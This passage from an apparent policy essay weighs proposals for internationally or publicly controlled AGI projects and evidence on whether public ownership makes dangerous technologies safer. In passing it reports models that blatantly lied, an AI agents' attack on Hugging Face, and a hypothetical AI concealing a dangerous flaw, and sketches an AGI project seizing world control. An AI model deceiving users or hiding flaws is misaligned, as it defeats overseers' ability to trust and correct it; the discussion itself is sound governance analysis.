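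Member states would support the consortium and share its results, beginning with scientific discoveries. Any country could join the treaty, but only vetted researchers would see the most advanced work. Hausenloy and colleagues give no budget or voting rules, and they set aside the question of whether governments would agree. *Taking control* promises democratic oversight, with world leaders and AI experts judging which work is safe. Neither proposal explains what would happen if American and Chinese members disagreed about what is safe, which is a serious omission because a single laboratory would have a monopoly on the technology.

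"CERN for AI" can also mean something much milder. *CERN for AI*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes a public laboratory that would compete with private developers instead of replacing them. It would accept money from companies after screening them and let them build on its research. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses the phrase for a merger of the leading developers' efforts into one secure and transparent project, which is closer to Hogarth's idea.

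### A US government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted and supported a national project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the US government would take charge of developing it by about 2028. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as calling it "an insane proposition" that the government would leave superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to a San Francisco start-up. He compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

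Aschenbrenner expected something like a joint venture between AI developers, cloud-computing companies and the state, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not think the government had to own the companies. Private firms would do much of the building, Congress would provide much of the money, and officials would make the most important decisions.

He worried about China far more than about profit. He thought start-ups could not stop Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that a technology this powerful needed a government chain of command. He also argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down for safety at the critical moment.

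The race model partly supports that last argument, because a bigger lead allows more care. Aschenbrenner's national project would end the race between American companies, but it might intensify the one between countries by convincing China that losing would be as bad as a disaster. If that raised China's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the United States would need twice the lead to be as careful as before.

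*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government could create such a project without buying any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel firms to accept contracts for national defence and can control the distribution of scarce supplies. If he directed enough chips to the project, nobody else in the country could train a frontier model. It is disputed whether he could do this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

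### An alliance on the model of Intelsat

The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, his colleague at the research organisation Forethought, wanted an arrangement that the United States might accept but could not turn into a dictatorship. They modelled it on Intelsat, a consortium that countries formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains MacAskill's draft treaty.

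The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would fund the project as investors and share its profits in proportion to their investments.

The project would own its models but hire one or more companies to develop them, so a company could still earn money from frontier AI as a contractor. Members would ban anyone else from training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, unless the project approved and could check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, so companies could do much more on their own.

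This project would be a profit-seeking developer because it would owe its investors a return, though governments would hold most of the shares. MacAskill relies on its monopoly to prevent a race, not on the absence of profit. He thinks that even a few months' pause at the right time could be extremely valuable, and that only a developer without close rivals could pause that long without being overtaken.

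Votes would depend on shares, which the draft treaty divides as follows:

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, and companies without votes | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the shares, could make them alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the contractor, releasing a model, changing the treaty, or limiting whom the AI may be loyal to, would need a two-thirds majority. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision. The United States could also pass one without the other founders if countries holding another 15% supported it. All the other countries, with 48% between them, could block a major decision but could not pass anything the United States opposed. If companies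 bought 10 of the last 23 percentage points, those shares would carry no votes, and the American share of the vote would rise to about 58%.

MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a further safeguard that his draft treaty leaves out. Two-thirds of the founding members would have to agree to major decisions, so the United States would always need at least five other founders on its side.

The plan also has physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted models. These measures could restrain an American government that ignored a vote. But MacAskill suspects the United States might refuse to let allies switch off its data centres, so he suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

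The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The reasoning is that people will be better at designing institutions for a world with AGI once they have had time to think and AI to help them. However, the United States would enter these negotiations with a veto over changes to the temporary treaty, and possibly with most of the control over the world's most powerful AI.

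Countries outside the project would also benefit if they stayed in "good standing" by not training models above the limit without permission and not attacking members. They would share the 10% of profits shown in the table, half split equally and half by population. If 200 countries qualified, one with 1% of the world's people would receive 0.075% of the profits, or $750 million out of every $1 trillion. Countries in good standing could also buy access to some of the project's models, and members would promise to respect their sovereignty and give them a fair share of newly valuable resources. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill wants outsiders to gain enough that they won't steal the models, start a careless rival project or threaten war.

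### Why several democracies should lead the first project

The case for this kind of membership appears in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). It starts from the possibility that whoever builds AGI first will end up governing the world:

1. Somebody has to decide whom an AGI obeys when its written principles are unclear, or when people want to change them. By default, this would be whoever governs the project.
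2. AGI might improve AI so quickly that the project soon had superintelligence, while everybody else was far behind.
3. The project could then automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop them from catching up.
4. Its governing board would therefore be a world government in practice, whatever its legal form.

This argument applies only if developers can make AI follow instructions and progress is extremely fast and concentrated in one place. Forethought thinks an explosion of AI progress is fairly likely but does not claim to know how large it would be.

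If it did happen, a company would be a bad choice for the first project, because corporate governance wasn't designed to control political power. The chief executive might ignore the board, and if he didn't, the largest shareholders would rule everybody else. A state would probably seize the company before that happened, but in a hurry and without involving its allies.

This objection differs from premise 2 because it would apply even to a company that took every sensible precaution. It would also apply to a charity such as OpenAI's, whose directors the public never elected, so anyone persuaded by it should worry almost as much about a nonprofit monopoly as about a commercial one.

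Several governments are better than one, on this view, because the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. Forethought gives three reasons for limiting control to democracies:

- The United States is unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy, so insisting on one might leave it to build AGI alone.
- A survey of 24 countries found that 64% of respondents approved of government by the army or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries likeliest to join the project.
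- Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten.

The third reason is the weakest, because by that measure replacing a dictator with a committee of ten is as big an improvement as giving a say to the nine-tenths of humanity the alliance would leave out.

Forethought rejects equal votes for every country, because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. It also rejects allocating votes by population, because AGI might let a country create huge numbers of digital citizens and outvote the rest. Fixed voting shares avoid both problems but could become very unfair if populations changed.

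Forethought acknowledges that this is not a complete case for an international project. A single project has its own dangers, and a country that might stop being democratic would hold 52% of the votes. MacAskill has also become more hesitant since he wrote his plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI progress will be less explosive and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. If he is right about the incentives, premise 2 is weaker than most supporters of these projects believe.

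### Seven safety features, and who could impose them

Hastings-Woodhouse asked how to make a US government project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether there should be one. She proposed seven features, based on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance and on precedents from nuclear power, aviation and car manufacturing. Nobody has tested the seven features together on an AI project.

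| Feature | What it involves | Would the state have to own the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Regular reports, extra reports when computing increases or a listed ability appears, and protection for staff who dissent | No. A US order of 2023, since revoked, required some reports from companies |
| Pauses | Any technical worker can stop a training run, and later stages need evidence of safety | No. A regulator could make this a condition of a licence |
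| Oversight board | Technical experts with legal power to refuse large training runs and risky internal uses | No. Congress could give a board this power over companies |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check safety practices, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe | No. A regulator could require both |
| Geopolitics division | Officials track rival countries and plan for crises | No, but a state has to do it |
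| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty | No, but it probably needs public money |
| Plan for automated research | Limits on how far AI may speed up AI research and what authority it may have | No, but inspectors would need constant access |

None of the seven strictly needs public ownership. The last comes closest, because an outside regulator could easily fall behind. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. A government that ran the laboratory could put its reviewers there from the start, but a law could also station inspectors permanently inside a company.

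She does see one advantage in a single project, which is that it could set its own thresholds for pausing without fear that a less careful company would gain from the delay. A regulator could remove much of this fear by applying the same thresholds to every company in the country, but it would have more developers to watch. Neither could bind developers abroad. She warns that a government project might accept more risk for fear that an adversary would overtake it, and recommends keeping the people who estimate China's progress separate from those who build the AI. Several scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, came to believe that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious.

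Her proposals would also slow the project down. Before each new stage, its staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete one for models much more advanced than today's, so she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A government that wanted to build AGI before China did would find these delays hard to accept.

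### Nonprofits without a state takeover

O'Neill and colleagues, who criticise economic growth as a goal, argue that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth may learn to pursue growth at humanity's expense. One of their remedies is to convert the main AI laboratories into nonprofits with a social purpose and collective ownership. Workers or other groups would make decisions democratically, and no outside shareholder would collect the profits. O'Neill and colleagues also see a strong case for nationalising AI development or for an international laboratory like CERN, because AI affects everyone, not only a company's employees.

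O'Neill and colleagues' claim about growth is speculative, since developers don't train models to increase national income. Their simpler claim, that competition for profit conflicts with safety, is close to premise 2. But their proposal has gaps where premise 4 matters most, because they don't explain who would pay for computing power, how governments would compensate shareholders, or what would stop a new company from hiring the converted laboratories' staff.

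Collective ownership might not remove the profit motive either. Staff in a workers' cooperative can share the surplus, so they have a financial interest in releasing products, much as OpenAI's employees do through their equity. A laboratory owned by the public as a whole would avoid this problem but would look more like a nationalised one.

Yoshua Bengio started the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It aims to build its own system, a "scientist AI", without taking control of AI from anyone else. O'Neill and colleagues describe a scientist AI as designed to explain the world rather than act in it. Such a system could help researchers without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero also hopes to use it to predict whether an action by a company's AI agent would cause harm, and to block the action if so.

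LawZero avoids the conflicts that OpenAI's founders created by trying to win the AI race. It needs neither investors nor a ban on rivals, but companies can ignore it. Anthropic has raised about 4,700 times LawZero's initial funding and sells what customers want, which is agents that act for them. Gans's model suggests that a charity would struggle to win these customers with a safer alternative. LawZero could have more influence by making safety cheaper for companies, or by developing a method that regulators could require companies to use.

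### Aguirre's case for building nothing yet

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, distrusts AI companies as much as the people who want to take AI away from them do. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he says many of the people racing to build AGI are driven by money, power or both. But he concludes nobody should build it under present circumstances, and he does not think any existing institution could safely take over the work.

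He argues that other countries would consider an AGI project a threat whether or not it succeeded, because an AI its developers couldn't control would endanger everybody, and one they could control would endanger every slower rival. Nuclear-armed governments might then sabotage the project or go to war to stop it. This would apply to a company under American protection, and even more obviously to an American government project.

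Aguirre allows for one good outcome, in which people build AGI carefully, with the agreement of many parties, and keep it from becoming an uncontrollable superintelligence. He accepts that an international body could do this, but points out that none exists or is likely to exist soon. He therefore disagrees with Hogarth and MacAskill partly about timing. They would create the institution and let it build AGI, whereas he would not let anyone build AGI merely because an institution might one day be ready.

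A ban requires less trust from countries than a shared laboratory does. Each government in MAGIC has to believe that the laboratory will be careful, share the benefits and never fall under another country's control, while a government that joins a ban only has to believe that nobody else is building AGI. But countries would gain no profits or discoveries by joining a ban, so their reason for complying would have to be fear of the technology. A ban would also need much the same system for detecting secret training runs.

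### Practical objections and replies

The best researchers might refuse to work for a government. MAGIC could make this worse, because its scientists would have to accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, and contracts that barred them from similar work elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that the laboratory would attract people because only it would have the most advanced systems. MacAskill would hire existing companies, which already employ the researchers, and thinks some people would rather join an international project than a purely American one. If the ban worked, no rival could offer researchers more money for the same work. But researchers could still leave the field, and some of the most safety-minded might do so.

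**Computing power.** Public laboratories have far less money than companies. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* (2025) notes that OpenAI and its partners had yet to secure the $100 billion they had just announced for data centres, and argues that new methods were creating openings for newcomers. This was a reasonable reply in early 2025, but it is much less convincing now that Anthropic's commitments for computing power are about eight times that sum. Lack of money is a serious objection to a European laboratory that has to compete, and to LawZero if it ever needs very large models. It matters much less for a monopoly, which doesn't have to outspend anyone and can slow down when money is short.

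**Delay.** Hogarth wrote in April 2023 that governments had until the end of that year to take control by regulating access to advanced chips. They did not, and treaties usually take years. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and turn them into a treaty later. MacAskill's temporary terms would also let members start before settling the hardest questions. He thinks a detailed plan is worth preparing now in case an event suddenly changes political opinion. That is sensible, but a project created in a panic might keep his plan's monopoly and drop its safeguards.

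Countries might refuse to join a treaty, or join and cheat. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model, so enforcing an agreement would not require monitoring every computer. But a limit on computing becomes less effective as methods improve. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needed 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023 would need only 10^24 in 2026, and MAGIC's original limit would no longer prevent anyone from training it. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, which would bring more organisations under the ban and make it harder to enforce.

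Cheating would also be harder to detect than with nuclear material. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but no physical trace in a data centre would distinguish a forbidden computation from a permitted one. She recommends research on chips that would refuse to run forbidden computations. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, concluded that related controls were possible in principle but might take several years to develop and deploy. Until they exist, a treaty would depend heavily on records from cloud companies and on tracking chips, and a government determined to cheat could falsify the records of its own data centres.

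## Whether public owners run dangerous technologies more safely

No state has yet run a frontier AI project whose record could show whether it was more careful than a company, so premise 3 would remain unproven even if a ban on rival developers were perfectly enforced. Researchers have studied how ownership affects safety in older fields, including nuclear power, pollution control, drinking water and nursing homes. Of the main studies, only the one on pollution and water compares governments with private owners. The others compare private owners with weaker and stronger reasons to seek profit, so they are more relevant to premise 2.

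### Nuclear reactors sold to market-driven firms

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The sellers were called "public utilities" because they served the public, but most were owned by shareholders. Regulators had set the sellers' prices to cover their costs. The buyers sold electricity at market prices, so they gained more from a reactor that ran well and lost more from one that stopped. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to save money.

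Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. Reported safety problems had been falling across the industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, so comparing only the sold reactors before and after the sales would have been misleading.

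The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes (a sign of a malfunction), fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions than the other reactors, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also generated much more electricity, so they did not become safer by running less.

Hausman suggests that the new owners improved maintenance because a safety problem could shut a plant for a long time. If a reactor earned $700,000 a day above its running costs, a 30-day shutdown would cost its owner $21 million. Maintenance that made such a shutdown 30 percentage points less likely would save $6.3 million on average, so the owner would gain by spending $5 million on it. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less reason to spend the money.

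In *Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai later re-examined the evidence on unplanned shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in data and method, they found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant in data from before 2008 or when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a short comment in 2019. The safest reading is that stronger profit incentives did not make these reactors measurably less safe, though the evidence that the incentives improved safety is weak.

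Hausman also lists reasons not to conclude that market incentives alone are enough to keep plants safe. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with smaller problems. Limited liability weakens owners' reasons to prevent a catastrophe, as it does for AI companies. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant and an owner who expects to keep running it. An owner about to close a reactor for good might skip repairs.

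Other research supports her emphasis on the regulator. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that US reactors that had longer operating-licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after adjustment for many other differences. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that scrutiny improves safety whoever owns the plant. Wolak and Taylor looked to the nuclear industry's relative success at managing risk for lessons for financial regulation. They also credit monitoring by the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

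*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites research on Indian states that handed their coal-fired power plants to autonomous companies, which the states still owned. Unplanned outages fell by 25%. The plants became more reliable under new management while remaining publicly owned, though they did not necessarily become safer.

### Pollution and drinking water

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) tests more directly whether public owners behave better. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The comparison adjusts for the type and size of facility, the state and year, local economic conditions and past violations.

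| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules during a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Being a "high-priority violator" of those rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report the results properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Any penalty, after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
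| A fine, after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action, after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The absolute differences in compliance are small. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke clean-air rules in a given year, and public ownership added about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large polluter, not just power plants and hospitals, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The evidence that regulators go easy on public bodies is weaker still, since only one of the three results is significant.

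Konisky and Teodoro offer a political explanation. A private utility can usually recover the cost of new equipment through its prices, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. If the regulator fines a public body, taxpayers or customers pay. Nor can the regulator credibly threaten to close it. In their example, the US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the Navy. Public bodies also have powerful allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of rulings over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption through legislation.

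The study cannot rule out that governments own the facilities that are hardest to run, and some of the violations are only missed tests or late reports. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) quotes Konisky as saying that privatisation is a possible solution but "not the only solution". Governments could also give public bodies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

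Even small differences in how strictly regulators treat public and private owners matter when choosing between regulating AI companies and nationalising them. A licensing authority that would refuse a company's dangerous release might hesitate to refuse one from its own government's laboratory. Nationalisation would remove the shareholders, but it could also weaken regulation.

### Nursing homes bought by private equity

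Evidence from nursing homes reflects much worse on profit-seeking ownership. A private equity fund typically borrows heavily to buy a company, tries to raise its value quickly and sells it after three to seven years. The fund's managers usually keep 20% of the gain. This arrangement gives them a stronger and more urgent reason to increase profits than most other owners have.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity funds bought between 2004 and 2015 with other for-profit homes. It used records of 4.2 million short-stay patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and counted deaths during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

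In a simple comparison, a buyout raised the death rate by 0.3 percentage points, about 2% of the average. But the homes also took in healthier patients after a buyout, which could hide worse care. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared patients by how far they lived from the nearest private equity nursing home relative to the nearest other nursing home. Patients tend to choose a nursing home nearby, and those who lived relatively close to a private equity home were about as ill as those who did not. By this method, going to a private equity home raised the death rate by about 2 percentage points, or 11%. They kept the 11% figure in the version published in 2024.

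They estimate that this amounted to about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. One reason may be that nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes' interest payments more than tripled.

The 11% figure applies most directly to patients who choose a home because it is close, though a further analysis gave a similar average for all the patients studied. Gupta and colleagues could only partly account for how the funds chose which homes to buy. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio used a similar method and found little evidence of worse care, but it did not look at deaths.

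Gupta and colleagues left out nonprofit homes because those homes might have different aims, so the result does not show that public or charitable homes are safer. Konisky and Teodoro's work does not settle the question for charities either. Gupta and colleagues report that fewer than a third of American hospitals are for-profit, so many of the private hospitals in Konisky and Teodoro's clean-air study were probably charities.

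Nuclear reactors and nursing homes both came under owners with stronger profit incentives, but the results differ sharply. A reactor that malfunctions may have to shut down, which immediately loses its owner money. A nursing home that cuts its staff can keep its income. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, paid a set amount per day regardless of quality, and patients seem to take little notice of published ratings. There is a similar distinction in the economic models of AI safety spending, between risks that customers can see and risks that they cannot.

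### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk and the Chernobyl reactor

The Soviet state, which had no shareholders, ran some of the most dangerous projects of the twentieth century. It produced anthrax for weapons at Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk. In the spring of 1979, workers there removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and ran the machines for several hours without replacing it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Anthrax drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. Soviet reports gave 66 deaths, while witnesses claimed about 105. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

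*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the release to a miscommunication about the filter. The programme was illegal because the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force since 1975.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, a state-owned power station in Soviet Ukraine, during a safety test. The operators had switched off some of its protective systems. Officials who knew of a design flaw that could make the reactor surge during a shutdown had not properly warned them. About 30 people died within months. The government announced the accident two days later, after monitors in Sweden detected the radiation.

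People who doubt premise 2 use such cases to argue that profit is not what makes developers reckless. The Soviet state had abolished private profit in its major industries, yet it invested heavily in nuclear and biological weapons and handled them no more safely than capitalist countries did. On this view, rivalry between states created the pressure to build the weapons, and secrecy prevented people from correcting mistakes. Both would remain if governments took over the AI companies, since the United States and China would still compete.

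These cases prove that owners can be reckless without a profit motive, but the pursuit of profit may still add to recklessness. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. A few famous accidents are not enough to show which kind of owner has more accidents.

Secrecy also explains the Soviet accidents better than rivalry does. Chernobyl was a civilian power station and not part of an arms race. Rivalry helps explain why the Soviet Union had an anthrax plant, but its main rival, the United States, had renounced biological weapons ten years before the accident there, though Soviet leaders may not have believed it.

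That American decision is the best example for the other side. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* reports that President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would stop developing biological weapons for offensive use and destroy its stockpiles. A government has many goals and collects taxes whether or not a particular project continues, so it can abandon a project that has become too dangerous. A company that sells little except frontier AI would lose almost all its income if it stopped developing it.

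The ability to abandon a dangerous technology is a real advantage of state control, but a state may not use it. The United States could do without biological weapons because it still had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and secretly continued its programme. According to *Anthrax revisited*, at least eight countries are known or believed to have had offensive weapons programmes that included anthrax. A government that thought AGI would decide its survival might be as unwilling to give it up as a start-up with only one product, while a large company with many other products could drop it.

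### Ownership, regulators or visible quality

| Case | Owner | Outside regulator | Could outsiders see poor safety? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors after their sale | Firms with stronger profit incentives | Strong | Mostly | No measurable loss of safety |
| US public power, hospitals and water | Governments, mostly local | Shared with private owners, perhaps more lenient | Partly | Somewhat more violations |
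| US nursing homes after a buyout | Private equity funds | Inspected homes, but public payments did not depend on quality | Hardly | More deaths |
| Sverdlovsk | Soviet military | None that was independent | No | Deadly leak and a cover-up |
| Chernobyl | Soviet state | Weak and not independent | No | Explosion and a delayed warning |

Ownership is the weakest explanation for these cases. Private owners did well with reactors and badly with nursing homes, and public owners did slightly worse than private ones under the same environmental laws. How easily outsiders can observe quality explains the contrast between reactors and nursing homes, but not the difference between public and private water utilities, which must run the same tests and file the same reports.

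The regulator's independence best explains these cases, provided that it includes the power to penalize careless owners. The American nuclear regulator could close a plant. Environmental regulators had less power over other public bodies, and nobody outside the Soviet state could overrule it. Nursing homes are the exception. Their regulators were independent of the owners, but independence was not enough because the regulators could not easily detect the harm from slightly worse care or penalize the owners for it.

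Fukushima also supports this explanation. A private company, Tokyo Electric Power, owned the Japanese plant where three reactors melted down in 2011, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulators. So the two worst nuclear power accidents happened under different kinds of owner, but in both cases the regulators were too close to the operator.

### What carries over to AI

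For premise 3, this means taking AI away from companies would not in itself make it safer. A public laboratory would need an overseer that could refuse its requests, and the overseer would probably belong to the same state. Some designs for a state-run project include a board with this power, but the environmental evidence suggests the board would find it harder to use against another part of the government than against a company. Military secrecy would make it harder still.

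Strong regulation of companies can also weaken. Mother Jones' *As Nuclear Reactors Proliferate, Trump Is Scaling Back Rules That Protect Workers* (2026) reported that US nuclear workers could receive up to five times more radiation without the rules that had kept their exposure well below the legal limit. Hausman found her favourable result for profit-seeking owners under stricter rules, and she warned that it might not hold under looser ones. AI companies have never faced an American regulator with comparable powers, so her result offers them little support.

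The civilian industries also had frequent small failures to learn from. A water utility that misses a test leaves a record, and a faulty pump can shut down a reactor long before the core melts. AI developers have small failures too, such as the agents' attack on Hugging Face, but nobody knows whether a developer with fewer of them is less likely to cause a catastrophe. An AI that concealed a dangerous flaw might have an excellent record until the flaw caused harm. In that respect frontier AI is more like nursing-home care than nuclear power, because an owner could cut back on safety without customers noticing.

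Large accidents are too rare to allow a reliable comparison of public and private owners, even in an old industry. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016) analysed 216 nuclear accidents and incidents of all sizes, twice as many as the best earlier dataset contained. With AI the problem would be worse. Suppose that each of five companies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and that public ownership would halve it. The world could expect one catastrophe every 200 years under the companies and one every 400 years under public owners. Halving the risk would be an enormous benefit, but several decades without a disaster would be likely under either, so the accident record could not show which owner was safer.

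## 2024 to 2026: the objection that a single controller is a danger in itself

A public laboratory that never had an accident could still be dangerous, because the people running it could use its AI against everyone else. Many proposals made since 2023 would increase this danger, since they would end the race by leaving only one developer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether ending the race this way is worth the added danger. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote it and call it a rough research note, tentatively conclude that the answer is no.

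Davidson and Hadshar use "centralising" to mean merging all the Western AGI projects or shutting down every one except the leader. They mostly treat "Western" as American, because they assume AGI will arrive too soon for a developer outside the United States and China to catch up. They count Google DeepMind as American because most of its data centres are in the United States. Centralising would need the government's help and might amount to nationalisation, but a private company that the government protected from all competition would also count as a single project.

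### Racing among American companies

A single project would have no American rival to race against. Davidson and Hadshar think this benefit is smaller than it looks, because teams within one project can race one another and the government could limit racing between companies by regulating them. Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reason to look for faults in one another's systems, to publish safety research to seem responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them.

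Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, replied that he had seen no such "race to the top" in the previous year. Companies had shared little safety research relevant to their own products, and some leading developers had not published a safety policy. He guessed that fewer than 500 people could check a technical argument that one company's AI was aligned and another's was not. Davidson answered that customers could rely on experts, such as a government institute, as they do for other products.

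Scher became somewhat more pessimistic in 2025, after several companies released models that blatantly lied and many customers, including him, switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed, though he doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better. He also said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

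The case against centralising therefore depends a good deal on regulation. If the government can hold several companies to a common standard, merging them adds little to domestic safety. If it can't, a merger looks more attractive, but a government that regulates badly might also run a laboratory badly. Davidson and Hadshar notice this problem, and expect good versions of both arrangements to be possible in much the same circumstances.

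### Racing with China

Davidson and Hadshar, like Aschenbrenner, think that a bigger lead over China would give the United States more time to pause at the critical stage, so speeding up now could reduce racing later. A merged project could pool the companies' chips and extend that lead.

However, China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the merged project. A government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

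The 2013 race model can show how much depends on China's response. Suppose the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of its nearest American rival and 0.2 ahead of China, and everyone's enmity starts at 0.5.

| Arrangement | Lead over the rival that matters | That rival's enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies without regulation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
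| Separate companies, with a law against undercutting one another on safety | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Merger, and the lead over China grows | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Merger, and the lead grows but China fears losing more | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Merger, and China merges its developers and catches up | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

It is fairer to compare a merger with regulated companies than with unregulated ones, which make it look good. Compared with regulated companies, a merger reduces the risk only if it increases the American lead by a larger proportion than it increases China's fear of losing. Nobody knows whether it would. The model also assumes that both sides know the size of the lead, whereas real governments would act on their estimates of it.

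*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in racing states might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. It adds that regulation, which can restrain a race inside one country, is much harder to apply between countries. In *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the leaders of an American project keep the option of abandoning the race if they find compelling evidence that they can't build AGI safely in time. Officials could easily write this into the project's rules, but they would have to act on it when they most feared China.

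Some critics thought Davidson and Hadshar had treated slowness as a drawback when it was the best reason to centralise. One commenter predicted that a single project would slow progress enormously, and cited nuclear fusion, where supporters of one large type of reactor won most of the government money for decades. Another replied that progress in fusion had depended on better magnets and electronics, so the field may have centralised because the problem was hard. Even if the first commenter was right about fusion, a delay in America would give safety researchers more time only if China did not use it to catch up.

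A joint American and Chinese project would avoid that difficulty. The case that it is necessary is also stronger, since no government can regulate both countries' developers. But Hadshar thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree to one, and another participant in the discussion expected each to run a secret project of its own, using information from spies in the shared one.

### Theft of the models

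A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If China stole the weights of the best American model, the American lead would shrink. Terrorists or criminals might also want the weights.

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and it might provoke serious attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. It could also have more staff for spies to recruit. In Hadshar's example, three companies with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000.

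Scher thinks several projects would be much easier to rob than one, because some will neglect security and thieves need to succeed only once. In his example, which uses numbers he says are made up, thieves have a 50% chance of robbing a single project. With three projects, they divide their efforts and have a 33% chance of robbing each one, but a 70% chance of robbing at least one. In this example, three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance of robbing each fell to about 21%.

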